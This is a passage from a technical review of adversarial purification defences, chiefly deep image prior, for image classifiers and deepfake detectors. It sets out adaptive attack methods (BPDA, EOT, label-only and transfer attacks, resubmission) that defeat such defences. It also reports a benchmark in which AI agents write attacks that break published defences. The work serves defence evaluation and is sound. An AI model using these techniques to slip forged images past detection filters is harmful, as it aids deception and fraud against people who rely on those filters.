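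The most important omission is an attacker who knew about the deep image prior purifier. Every perturbation targeted a detector alone, so the purifier was tested only against attacks that did not account for it. The gradient penalty faced a harder test in the white-box columns, where the attack ran on the defended network itself. The experiment does not show which defence would hold up better against an attacker who knew about both.

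Ilyas and colleagues used deep image prior to remove adversarial perturbations in 2017, and Kattamis and colleagues did so in 2019, both before Gandhi and Jain, who believed they were the first. Gandhi and Jain's 2020 experiment may well be the first on deepfakes.

### Newer detectors

Nobody seems to have published a replication, but more recent work gives strong evidence of the weakness that Gandhi and Jain set out to fix. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026), PGD with a budget of 9/255 succeeded 99.6% of the time against five detectors in the white-box setting, and 89.8% when the perturbation was computed on a different detector. *RAID* (2025) provides adversarial images computed on seven detectors together. Against detectors not used to make them, the images succeeded between 20.0% and 81.1% of the time at 16/255, a fairly large budget.

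Adversarial training helps these detectors, but not reliably. Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on PGD images, which cut the average success rate of three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2% when the perturbations came from a detector of the same design and the test images came from the same dataset as the training images. On a second dataset, which the detectors had not been trained on, the rate rose from 53.0% to 58.4%. These rates count every misclassified image, so some of the failures on the second dataset are ordinary errors. The perturbations also came from detectors without adversarial training, so even the 20.2% was measured against an attacker who had not adapted to the defence.

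Some attackers evade detection by adjusting the image generator instead of perturbing pixels. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (Shahjahan, Ben Hamza and colleagues, 2026) tested seven detectors from 2024 and 2025 on fakes from a generator that an earlier team had adjusted in this way. Accuracy ranged from 48.7%, no better than guessing, to 81.9%. The paper's own defence, which combines frequency statistics with training on shuffled image patches and noise residuals, raised the best detector to 97.15%. Neither deep image prior nor a Lipschitz bound is designed for such fakes, because they have no clean version for a purifier to recover and no correctly classified image nearby for a certificate to protect.

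The closest recent test of purification, *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), studied three detectors that rebuild an image with a generative model and look at the small differences between the copy and the original. White-box attacks at 8/255 reduced their accuracy to nearly 0%. Purifying the attacked images with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it, mostly raised accuracy only to about 50%, the level of guessing.

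Purification also lowered the three detectors' accuracy on clean images, to 62.8%, 51.1% and 53.8%. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the purifier erasing the faint traces that the detectors rely on. Deep image prior could erase them too, since an untrained network reproduces fine detail late in fitting. Gandhi and Jain's ResNet had trained on blurred images and probably depended less on such detail, so its results may not carry over to detectors that rely on faint traces.

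## Attackers who know about the purification step

Gandhi and Jain, like almost everyone who has tested deep image prior as a defence, computed their perturbations against a classifier with no purifier in front of it. An attacker who knows about the purifier would look for a perturbation that survives it. The most direct way is to run PGD on the purifier and classifier together. This requires the gradient of the whole system, including the hundreds or thousands of fitting rounds that produce the purified image. Some designers of purifiers have argued that this gradient is too hard to compute, and counted that difficulty as part of the protection.

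### The argument from thousands of steps

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2017 that gradient attacks on the full system were infeasible for their defence, Invert-and-Classify. The defence searches a trained generator for the output nearest to the incoming image, and they called this search non-differentiable. It typically takes more than 2,000 steps of gradient descent. An attacker could in principle write out all the steps as one very deep network and backpropagate through it, but Ilyas and colleagues could not make such an attack work.

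They then tried two attacks that avoid differentiating the search:

- *A substitute for the whole system.* They trained an ordinary network to copy the labels that the defended system gave to photographs of faces, and included some training images perturbed against the inner classifier. FGSM and BIM perturbations computed on the substitute did not carry over to the defended system.
- *A substitute for the search alone.* They trained a network to imitate the search, connected it to the real generator and classifier, and attacked the combination. The imitation was easy to fool, but the perturbations typically failed against the real system.

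Both attacks targeted the trained generator. The deep image prior version was tested only against perturbations computed on the classifier without the purification step. That version ran for at most 500 rounds, so the argument based on the amount of computation is also weaker for it.

Ilyas and colleagues also searched the generator's range for pairs of nearly identical images that the classifier labelled differently. Of the pairs that were close enough, 57% had different labels. When they passed these images through the full defence, the labels agreed, apparently because the defence's own search never reproduced its input exactly. They wrote that they would not want to base the system's security on this error.

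*Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) also presents a non-differentiable purification step as an obstacle to attacking the purifier and classifier together.

Gradient descent is differentiable, though. Each step is a formula that turns the current weights and the target image into new weights, and backpropagation can pass through a chain of such formulas. In the linear model of deep image prior, the result is very simple. After t rounds, the purifier has multiplied each pattern wᵢ in the image by φᵢ = 1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᵗ. If P is the matrix that does this, the purified image is Px, and the chain rule gives the gradient for the whole system:

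∇ₓL(Px) = P · g, where g is the classifier's gradient at Px

The attacker only has to filter the classifier's gradient the way the purifier filters the image, whether t is 100 or 10,000. Real networks are not linear, so the attacker has to backpropagate through every round, which takes a lot of memory and can make the gradients vanish or explode. These problems hinder one kind of attack but do not make harmful perturbations rarer.

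### Obfuscated gradients and ways around them

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this problem in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. A defence has obfuscated gradients if its gradients are missing, random or misleading, so that gradient-based attacks fail even though harmful perturbations exist within the budget. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found obfuscated gradients in seven. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

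Athalye and colleagues only partially broke Defense-GAN, which is nearly the same method as Invert-and-Classify. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under their attack. They attributed this to imperfections in its search, not to the principle behind the defence. The generator can produce images that fool the classifier, and a perfect search would return them unchanged.

Evaluators have several ways to attack a system whose gradient is unusable. Each can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness.

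**Backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA)** runs the purifier forwards, but uses the derivative of a simpler function when computing the gradient. This function is usually the identity, which returns its input unchanged. With the identity, the attacker purifies the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the purified image and uses that gradient to update the unpurified image.

BPDA with the identity works well if the purified image changes in step with the incoming one. An early-stopped network breaks that assumption because it reproduces some changes almost fully and others hardly at all. In the linear example after 100 rounds, with a linear classifier that has 10% of its gradient energy in the fast component, an ℓ2 attack that uses the true gradient keeps 32% of the effect that an ordinary attack has without a purifier. BPDA with the identity keeps only 14%, the same as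 an attack that ignores the purifier, because a linear classifier has the same gradient at every image. With a real classifier, BPDA gains something from computing the gradient at the purified image, but it still uses much of its perturbation budget on patterns that the purifier removes.

**Expectation over transformation (EOT)** deals with randomness. A deep image prior purifier starts from new random weights each time, so the same image can give different gradients, and even different labels, from one run to the next. EOT averages the gradient over K runs with different random choices r₁, …, r_K:

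(1/K) · Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(g(x, rₖ)), y)

When an attacker averages over K random purifications, the random error in the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many purifications. With too few, the attack may move almost at random and make the defence look robust. If the defender always uses the same random numbers and the attacker knows them, the attacker doesn't need to average.

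**Transfer attacks** compute the perturbation on another system, such as the undefended classifier, and need no gradient from the defence. A successful attack proves that the defence can be broken, but a failed one may only mean that the two systems are different. The substitute-model tests of Invert-and-Classify have this weakness.

**Label-only attacks** use nothing but the predicted class, so obfuscated gradients cannot mislead them. HopSkipJump, for example, finds a point on the decision boundary, makes small random changes to it and records which side of the boundary each one lands on. From these answers it estimates the direction that leads most directly across. If the boundary is nearly flat there, the cosine of the angle between the estimate from n tries and the true direction in d dimensions is about

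1 / √(1 + πd / 2n)

A cosine of 1 means that the estimated gradient direction matches the true one perfectly. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, 100 queries give a cosine of about 0.14 and 2,500 give about 0.58. HopSkipJump has to make such an estimate many times, so a few thousand queries allow few accurate estimates. A randomised purifier makes the estimates less accurate still, because some of the recorded labels will be wrong.

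### Nine defences tested again

Croce and colleagues used these techniques to re-test nine defences that do extra computation on each incoming image, changing either the image or the classifier's weights or internal values. The attacker knew everything about the defence except its random numbers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255 (2/255 for closed-loop control) and running time as a multiple of the classifier's.

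| Defence | Reported | Re-measured | Classifier alone | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based denoising | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| ATLD+ | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| SODEF | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
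| Contrastive purification | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Anti-adversary | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |

The last five defences used an adversarially trained classifier, and none of them improved on it. Four lowered its accuracy by 1 to 5.5 percentage points. The defences' apparent robustness came from the adversarial training, and the extra step made classification up to 407 times slower.

The first four defences started from a classifier with almost no robustness, as deep image prior defences usually do. Three of them gained less than six points over the classifier alone. The other, score-based denoising, gained 33.7 points. This is a real improvement if no better attack exists, but a moderately sized adversarially trained network does better in a tiny fraction of the running time.

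Changhao Shi and colleagues designed the self-supervised purifier, which adjusts an image until the classifier gives similar outputs for two altered copies of it. Their 51.02% result came from FGSM perturbations computed on the classifier alone. FGSM was often a stronger attack than PGD in their tests. This is a warning sign because PGD takes many steps and should do at least as well as FGSM, which takes one. The same reversal appears in the defence-unaware results for deep image prior on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

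Croce and colleagues attacked this purifier with a modified BPDA. They averaged the classifier's gradients over all the purifier's intermediate images, instead of using only the final one, so that the perturbation pushed the whole sequence towards the wrong class. After 1,000 iterations, accuracy was 3.7%.

The identity approximation can make a defence look more robust than it is, as it did for score-based denoising. Jongmin Yoon and colleagues' defence adds noise to the image, removes it in ten steps with a trained network, repeats this ten times and averages the classifier's probabilities. Their strongest attack combined EOT with BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity. Croce and colleagues pointed out that the approximation was unnecessary because the purifier consists of ordinary network passes. They backpropagated through all of it and averaged 200 random runs at each attack step.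 Ten steps of this attack were enough to reduce accuracy to less than half the reported figure. They also changed other details of the attack, so the approximation may not account for the whole difference.

An approximate gradient can be enough for an attack to succeed. Closed-loop control corrects the classifier's internal values by running an optimisation on each image. Its designers argued that the gradient of this optimisation was too difficult to calculate. Croce and colleagues instead held the optimisation's corrections fixed and computed the gradient of the final pass through the network. When they repeated the original 20-step PGD test, accuracy was 34.5%, compared with the 50% the designers had reported. With the approximate gradient, the same number of steps reduced accuracy to 9.5%, and a stronger version of PGD reduced it to 5.6%.

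Label-only attacks can expose a defence that merely disrupts the search for perturbations. The anti-adversary method changes each image to raise the classifier's confidence in the label it already gives, so it cannot change any label, apart from rounding errors. It still appeared to add robustness because very high confidence flattens the loss that most attacks follow. Croce and colleagues ran RayS, a label-only attack, with 10,000 queries and measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without the defence. The method's designers had also run a label-only attack, but measured 86.0%, close to the 88.0% accuracy on clean images. They had probably used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon.

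Even a transfer test can overstate robustness because of a software default. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a successful perturbation. It fails on most images against a robust classifier, so a tester who transfers its output to the defended system is mostly testing clean images. SODEF's accuracy was 60.9% in such a test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues transferred the perturbations that raised the loss most, whether or not those perturbations had fooled the original classifier.

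None of the nine defences uses deep image prior, and neither do the 14 others of the same general kind listed in an appendix, which include Defense-GAN.

### Ding and colleagues' own adaptive tests

The most direct evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who tested their method and four other purifiers on CIFAR-10 against attackers who knew about the defences. One attack was PGD using BPDA with the identity, and they report accuracy after 15 iterations. At a budget of 2/255, their method and DIPDefend held up, while the accuracy of three trained purifiers fell sharply. Their method beat DIPDefend by about three percentage points at that budget and by about ten at larger budgets, where it also beat the weakest trained purifier by up to 50 points.

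They also ran HopSkipJump with 200, 1,000 and 2,500 queries. Their method did best at all three query counts, and they describe it as robust up to about 1,000 queries, a number they consider acceptable.

These tests are good evidence that the two untrained purifiers withstand this particular form of BPDA better than the trained ones do. They are weak evidence of robustness, because the identity is an especially poor approximation of Ding's method. Its fourth step takes a blend x_b on the decision boundary and moves it away from the incoming image x₀:

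x_m = x_b + 0.5(x_b − x₀) = 1.5x_b − 0.5x₀

The incoming image therefore has a negative coefficient in the result. If the blend contains a fraction φ of a pattern that the attacker adds to x₀, the shifted image contains 1.5φ − 0.5 of that pattern.

| Share of the pattern in the blend | Share in the shifted image |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 67% | 50% |
| 33% | 0% |
| 5% | −43% |

BPDA with the identity always assumes that 100% of a pattern passes through purification. For a pattern that the network has reproduced by less than a third, the true share is negative, so the attack moves the purified image opposite to the intended direction and may make the correct class more likely. This calculation ignores how the perturbation changes which rounds the method selects, and the shift happens only if the label changes during fitting. But an attacker who has read the algorithm can reverse the sign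 of the gradient for these patterns.

The attacks also used fairly few iterations and queries. Ding and colleagues ran 15 iterations, whereas Croce and colleagues used 1,000 to break the self-supervised purifier. Croce and colleagues also made four times as many label-only queries, using RayS, which they consider a more efficient attack. Ding and colleagues do not mention averaging over the network's random starting weights in their adaptive tests. They did not run these tests on ImageNet, where their method had its largest advantage over DIPDefend under defence-unaware attack.

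A designer's own adaptive attack is generally a poor test of a defence's robustness. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. No independent adaptive evaluation of a deep image prior defence appears to have been published.

### What a stronger test would need

A better evaluation would start by backpropagating through the fitting process. With two million weights at four bytes each, one copy of the network takes 8 megabytes. Keeping the weights from all 1,000 rounds would take 8 gigabytes, and the values inside each layer would add more. An evaluator can save most of this memory by storing the weights only every 32 rounds and recomputing the rounds in between when the backward pass reaches them. This requires holding about 64 copies at a time, or half a gigabyte, and adds roughly the computation of one more fitting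 run. The common shortcut of differentiating an optimisation using only the conditions that hold at its minimum does not apply here, because early stopping ends the run before the network reaches a minimum.

The evaluator then has to check that the gradient is useful, for example by changing the image slightly, purifying it again and comparing the change in loss with the change the gradient predicted. If the gradient has vanished or exploded, some substitutes are better than the identity. One is a filter that approximates how much of each pattern the network reproduces, as P does in the linear model. Another is to fit the network and adjust the perturbation at the same time, as Darestani and colleagues did for MRI reconstruction.

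An evaluation should include an attack on the stopping rule. An attacker could average gradients over the intermediate outputs, as in the attack that broke the self-supervised purifier, to cause a misclassification at every round after the picture becomes recognisable. If this succeeded, no stopping point would recover the right label, but the perturbation would have to consist largely of patterns that the network fits early.

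Some further checks cost less effort:

- Transfer perturbations made for other systems, including low-frequency ones and those that Gittings and colleagues built with a deep image prior.
- Run a label-only attack with at least 10,000 queries, and report how accuracy changes with the number.
- Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. If it never does, or if it rises with the budget as it did in Zhu and colleagues' BIM tests, the attack is not working properly.

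Computing time is the main obstacle to these attacks. DIPDefend takes about 31 seconds to reconstruct an ImageNet image. A gradient attack with 100 steps, averaging over ten random starts at each step, needs 1,000 reconstructions, which take 8.6 hours per image before counting the backward passes. Attacking 100 images would take 36 days on one processor, or one day on 36 processors. A label-only attack with 10,000 queries would take 3.6 days per image. CIFAR-10 images are much smaller, so an evaluator can reconstruct many at once.

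This much computation is a burden for a research group measuring accuracy over many images, but an attacker may have only one image to get past the classifier. Croce and colleagues suggest that a slow defence could be worthwhile if it forced the attacker to use even more computation than the defender. Its value would depend on what a successful attack is worth, and the defender would also have to run it on every harmless image.

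### How far the other results carry over

Without a test of this kind, the case against deep image prior rests partly on an imperfect analogy with the defences that Croce and colleagues broke. Those defences took at most a few dozen optimisation steps, while deep image prior takes hundreds or thousands, so its gradients may be harder for an attacker to use. Most of the broken defences also relied on a trained network, which can have adversarial inputs of its own. Deep image prior starts from new random weights for each image, and in the linear model it only filters its input.

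A filter cannot protect the classifier from patterns it lets through, so the defended system can be only about as robust as the bare classifier is to perturbations built from patterns that the network fits early. Darestani and colleagues' MRI experiments provide more direct support, although the experiments measured image error, not labels.

Ding's method would therefore very likely fall far below its 83.1% against PGD at 8/255 if the attacker properly accounted for the purifier. How far it would fall is much less certain. The four re-tested defences without a robust classifier ended up between 3.7% and 33.7%, and a deep image prior could plausibly fall anywhere in that range or somewhat outside it.

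### Automating the attack

For each defence in these re-evaluations, an expert had to read the code, find what was blocking the gradient and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could do this work. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and 24 simplified versions written for a self-study course. None of the 46 papers mentions deep image prior in its title.

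An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a perturbation budget, and has to produce adversarial images. It succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half of the accuracy on clean images. The most successful model on the research code was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which broke 11 of the 51 implementations. Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages and counted how many implementations reached each one:

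| Stage | Implementations completed, of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from images to class scores | 31 |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
| Carry out a working PGD attack | 11 |

In half of the 40 failures, the agent could not get the published code into a usable form, so it never got as far as working with gradients. On the simplified versions, which have easy-to-read code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of 24 defences (75%). Old software was a particular problem, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written in the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

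The benchmark includes several of Croce and colleagues' nine defences, so we can compare the agents with human experts. The clean accuracy below is from the benchmark, and the agent column gives the lowest accuracy any agent reached. The two teams' set-ups may differ in detail.

| Defence | Clean images | Best agent | Croce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised purification | 86.5% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
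| ATLD+ | 91.3% | 64.4% | 12.6% |
| Score-based denoising | 85.3% | 85.5% | 33.7% |
| Contrastive purification | 88.9% | 89.5% | 58.4% |

The agents almost matched the experts on one purifier and made no progress on two others. A tester who relied on these agents would have reported that attacks did not affect score-based denoising. An agent's failed attack, like any other failed attack, is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

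The scores soon improved. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, July 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations. The strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. Coding agents have advanced a great deal since, so current ones would probably do considerably better.

Even in March 2025, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model, and running one agent on all 75 implementations took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At those prices, the expert labour of writing an adaptive attack is no longer a good reason to publish a purifier without testing it against one. For deep image prior, most of the remaining expense is the computing time needed to run the purifier thousands of times.

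## When the defences help

An adaptive attack is a threat only if the attacker can tailor the image to the defence. An attacker with full access to the system can keep adjusting the image until it gets through, but someone who altered an image last year cannot revise it when a defender adds a purifier today. The defence also has to be fast enough for its setting, since the slowest reconstructions take half an hour and a live service may have a fraction of a second.

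### Images perturbed before the defence existed

For these images, accuracy under defence-unaware attack is the right measure, and deep image prior does fairly well on it. Ding and colleagues' method correctly classified 83.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 67.8% of ImageNet images after PGD at 8/255. Purifiers built on trained diffusion models do at least as well. The best known, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and removes it with the trained network. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced it and reports 90.37% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 perturbations that AutoAttack computed on the undefended classifier.

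Replacing the classifier is a less demanding defence against perturbations made for the old one. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 86.0% accuracy under PGD perturbations computed on an ordinary network, 1.3 points below its accuracy on clean images. A gradient penalty should help in the same way. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' penalised ImageNet network had 63.59% accuracy in a harder test, with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. A certificate adds little here, because a perturbation of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 can be 12 times as long as the usual certified radius.

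Some old perturbations can be countered with hardly any defence. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted AutoAttack images back to whole-number RGB values, and the classifier got 38.25% of them right. A smoothing filter raised this to 55.85%. An attacker who sends a real file has to save it first, which rounds the values in the same way. Laboratory tests that skip this rounding can therefore overstate a purifier's effect, because some of the perturbations it removes would have been destroyed by saving the file.

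### Perturbations borrowed from another model

An attacker without access to the classifier can still craft perturbations on a substitute network, and the choice of substitute greatly affects how well the attack works. The network that was 86.0% accurate against perturbations from an ordinary network was only 64.2% accurate when they came from an independent copy with the same robust training. A defender who publishes the training recipe should expect the lower accuracy.

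The evidence for deep image prior is mixed. In the deepfake study, it corrected all 20 transferred attacks that had fooled the detector, which puts its true success rate on such images above 83%. But in Zhu and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, DIPDefend raised VGG19's accuracy under transferred FGSM only from 48% to 50%. The two studies differ in task, classifier, number of rounds and image size, so it is hard to say which result is more typical.

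Gradient penalties have weaker support in this setting. Differences between training runs could explain the average gain of about ten points on deepfakes. The results on ImageNet are much better, but they come from a modern network with a smooth activation function. A certificate holds for any perturbation shorter than its radius, regardless of where the perturbation came from. Attackers who rely on transfer often use large perturbations to make up for not having the model, so many of these will exceed the radius.

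### Unlimited tries

A purifier that uses fresh random numbers gives the attacker a new chance with every submission. If a perturbed image gets the wrong label in a share q of runs, the chance of at least one wrong label in N runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q = 10%, the attacker has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 99.5% chance in fifty. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, point out that spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier attempts, so an attacker can keep trying. They corrected errors in earlier gradient code and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications gave a wrong label. The robust accuracy of diffusion purification then fell below 17.19%. *FlowPure* (2025) allowed ten resubmissions and found that none of the purifiers it tested, including its own, was practically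 viable.

Deep image prior has the same weakness if each run starts from new random weights. If the defender instead computes the starting weights from a secret key and the file, the same file always gets the same answer, but changing one pixel value by one step produces new starting weights. Using the same secret starting weights for every image prevents this, but it gives the attacker one fixed system to study.

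Taking a vote over several runs also helps against some attacks. Kassis and colleagues found that voting restored part of the robustness that diffusion purifiers had lost, but low-frequency perturbations then reduced it to about zero. Deep image prior may be vulnerable to these perturbations too, because it reproduces low frequencies first. Voting is also slow, with eleven runs of DIPDefend taking almost six minutes per image.

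Query-only attacks have so far looked weak against purifiers. Under Square Attack in ℓ∞, DiffPure kept 85.42% accuracy, while the classifier alone kept 0.33%. Later gradient attacks were far more effective against purifiers, so the high figure probably reflects how hard it is to find adversarial examples through queries. Query attacks on a slow purifier also use the defender's computing time, so limiting queries protects that time as well as the accuracy of the labels.

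A classifier trained with a gradient penalty has no randomness to exploit. Resubmitting a file gives the same answer, so accuracy under AutoAttack remains a reasonable guide to the classifier's robustness. A certificate holds regardless of the number of queries.

### An attacker with the full system

Nobody has run a strong adaptive attack on deep image prior, but results on diffusion purifiers show how such attacks can affect a well-regarded purifier. DiffPure scored 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in its original evaluation. That evaluation used AutoAttack with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing every denoising step.

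Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with backpropagation through a shortened version of the purifier. They ran PGD for 200 steps, averaged each gradient over 20 random runs, and measured 46.84% robust accuracy. *DiffAttack* (2023) reached 46.88% with a different method. *ADBM* (2024) backpropagated through the whole purifier and measured 45.83%. The re-evaluation in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave a higher figure, 55.96%.

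BPDA had missed most of this weakness. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 81.45% accuracy under BPDA. GDMP, which guides its reconstruction with the incoming image, kept 75.59% under BPDA but only 24.06% under Lee and Kim's own attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that blurring and JPEG compression barely change an image, so BPDA can approximate them with the identity function, but diffusion purifiers change even clean images a lot, which makes that approximation poor. Deep image prior also changes clean images, so Ding and colleagues' gradient test, which used BPDA with the identity, may have missed weaknesses in it too.

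The remaining robustness depends on what the attacker knows about the random numbers. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, attacked a diffusion purifier using the same random numbers that it later used for classification. Accuracy fell from 71.9% to 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 63.7% to 29.5% on ImageNet. A defender can prevent the attacker from knowing the numbers by drawing new ones each time, and accuracy was 77.4% when perturbations made for one set of numbers were tested with another. Randomness therefore protects against a single attempt, but it protects much less against an attacker who can try again, so the lower figures are safer to plan with.

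The table compares current alternatives on the same datasets and budgets. The adversarially trained models are those Bunzel lists as leaders on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* proposes FreqPure, a diffusion purifier that keeps part of the incoming image's low frequencies at every step. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then under attack. For FreqPure, the second figure is the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack results where both exist.

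| Test | Adversarial training | FreqPure | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 92.52% / 62.50% | – / 39.60% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 92.52% / 87.89% | – |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 71.88% / 59.77% | 77.78% / 51.58% |

Adversarial training leads in both ℓ∞ rows, and the difference in the ℓ2 row is too small to mean much. The classifiers differ in size, which matters most on ImageNet. FreqPure used an ordinary ResNet-50 there, and the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in the same comparison kept only 39.11%. However, the attack on FreqPure used approximate gradients and did not allow repeated tries, and its designers concede that computing accurate gradients remains difficult, so FreqPure's figures could fall further under a stronger attack than those of a fixed network.

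Certified networks are hard to compare with the entries in this table because their figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy. The closest comparison is in ℓ2, where LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.424. The true gap to the table's 87.28% could be much smaller.

Even attacks with exact gradients may stop too early. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026) tested purifiers on the web pages that AI agents read, and running the attack for longer cut one diffusion purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. The two purifiers checked at a budget of 128/255 still had 30% and 35% accuracy. That budget is large enough to turn any page uniformly grey, which would leave the agent guessing, so unless guessing does that well on the task, the attack had not found the worst case.

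The computation an attack requires is a real obstacle for researchers and a smaller one for attackers. *Keep It Real* (2025) first attacked a diffusion purifier using a trained U-Net to approximate its gradient, and did no better than random noise. A second attack ran 100 steps of PGD on 64 images that the system had classified correctly and reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1%. This took two days on two A100 graphics processors, or 1.5 processor-hours per image, which is feasible for someone who needs to get only one picture past a filter.

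According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, RobustBench asks for defences without randomness or an optimisation loop, because defences with these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. A deep image prior purifier has both features. RobustBench does welcome results from adaptive attacks.

### Hours for one image

Deep image prior is probably most useful to a forensic examiner with a single disputed picture. The image is fixed, the person who made it cannot try again, and the examiner can wait half an hour for a fit. The examiner can also run checks that an automatic filter cannot. One is to run twenty fits from different random starts, which takes about ten hours at 30 minutes each, and see whether the label depends on the start. Another is to follow the label through the rounds, which may reveal the pattern that Lin, Pfister and Zhang saw,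 in which the correct class appears first and is then replaced by the wrong one. That pattern is a clue at most, because nobody seems to have measured how often it occurs with clean images.

The method's other advantage is that it needs no training data. Lin and colleagues put a diffusion purifier trained on CIFAR-10 in front of a CIFAR-100 classifier, and accuracy on clean images fell from 81.86% to 38.09% because the purifier redrew unfamiliar objects as ones like those in its training data. An examiner with microscope slides or satellite pictures may have no suitable diffusion model, but an untrained network works on both kinds of image.

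The main risk is a false accusation. The deepfake study purified only ten real photographs, too few to show how often the method would flag a genuine one. To measure that rate, an examiner would have to run the same procedure on many genuine images from the same kind of source. At 30 minutes an image, 1,000 images would take 500 hours, or about three weeks, on one graphics processor.

Spending more computing time on an image does not improve a classifier trained with a gradient penalty, though it allows a comparison with the output of a differently trained network. The extra time could improve a robustness certificate, because a local Lipschitz constant takes longer to compute than a global one but gives a larger certified radius. However, exact methods for computing it so far only work on very small networks. An attacker who expects the defence can also prepare for it.

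### A live filter

A service that checks a million images a day on a single processor has less than a tenth of a second for each. The table applies published running times to that workload. The first row uses the deepfake study's time, the next two use Zhu and colleagues' ImageNet times, and the last two use Lin and colleagues' ImageNet times.

| Method | Time per image | 1,000 images | Processors for a million a day |
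|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image prior, 6,000 rounds | 30 minutes | 500 hours | 20,800 |
| DIPDefend | 31 seconds | 8.6 hours | 359 |
| Grading by strength | 14 seconds | 3.9 hours | 162 |
| Diffusion purifier | 5.11 seconds | 1.4 hours | 59 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 0.005 seconds | 5 seconds | 1 |

The times come from different machines. Newer hardware would shorten all of them, but fitting a network would still take several thousand times longer than running one. Faster versions of deep image prior have mostly saved time by skipping work. Zhu and colleagues skip the reconstruction for lightly perturbed images, and Huang's shared network still needs at least 1,200 iterations per image. Trained purifiers are improving faster. Xuelong Dai and colleagues use filters and a super-resolution model, and report an average 44-fold speed-up over earlier diffusion defences.

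A service could reserve deep image prior for suspicious images. If a quick check flagged 1% of a million images, DIPDefend would need about four processors. This arrangement would be no more secure than the quick check, because an attacker who evaded the check would also avoid DIPDefend.

Gradient penalties and certified networks suit a live filter much better. A penalty adds nothing to the running time, and a Lipschitz certificate needs only one pass through the network and a little arithmetic. For most live filters, the practical choice is between an adversarially trained network, which has higher measured accuracy at ordinary perturbation budgets, and a certified network, which comes with a proof of robustness at small budgets.

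### A purifier in front of a certified classifier

The two defences act at different points, so they can be combined. Suppose a certified classifier receives the purified image and has a certificate of radius R there. If the purifier multiplies the size of any change by at most K, a perturbation δ of the incoming image moves the purified image by at most K‖δ‖. The class stays the same whenever K‖δ‖ < R, so the certificate at the original input has radius R/K. With R = 0.141, a purifier with K = 2 halves the radius to 0.07, and one with K = 0.5 doubles it to 0.28.

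In the linear model, early stopping is harmless. If f₀ is the output of the network before any fitting, the purified image after t rounds is

D(x) = Px + (I − P)f₀

where P is the filter that multiplies each pattern wᵢ by its fitted fraction φᵢ. Changing x by δ changes the output by Pδ, so K is the largest φᵢ, which is at most 1 when the rates lie between 0 and 1. After 100 rounds in the running example K is 0.994, and the radius grows by a mere 0.6%.

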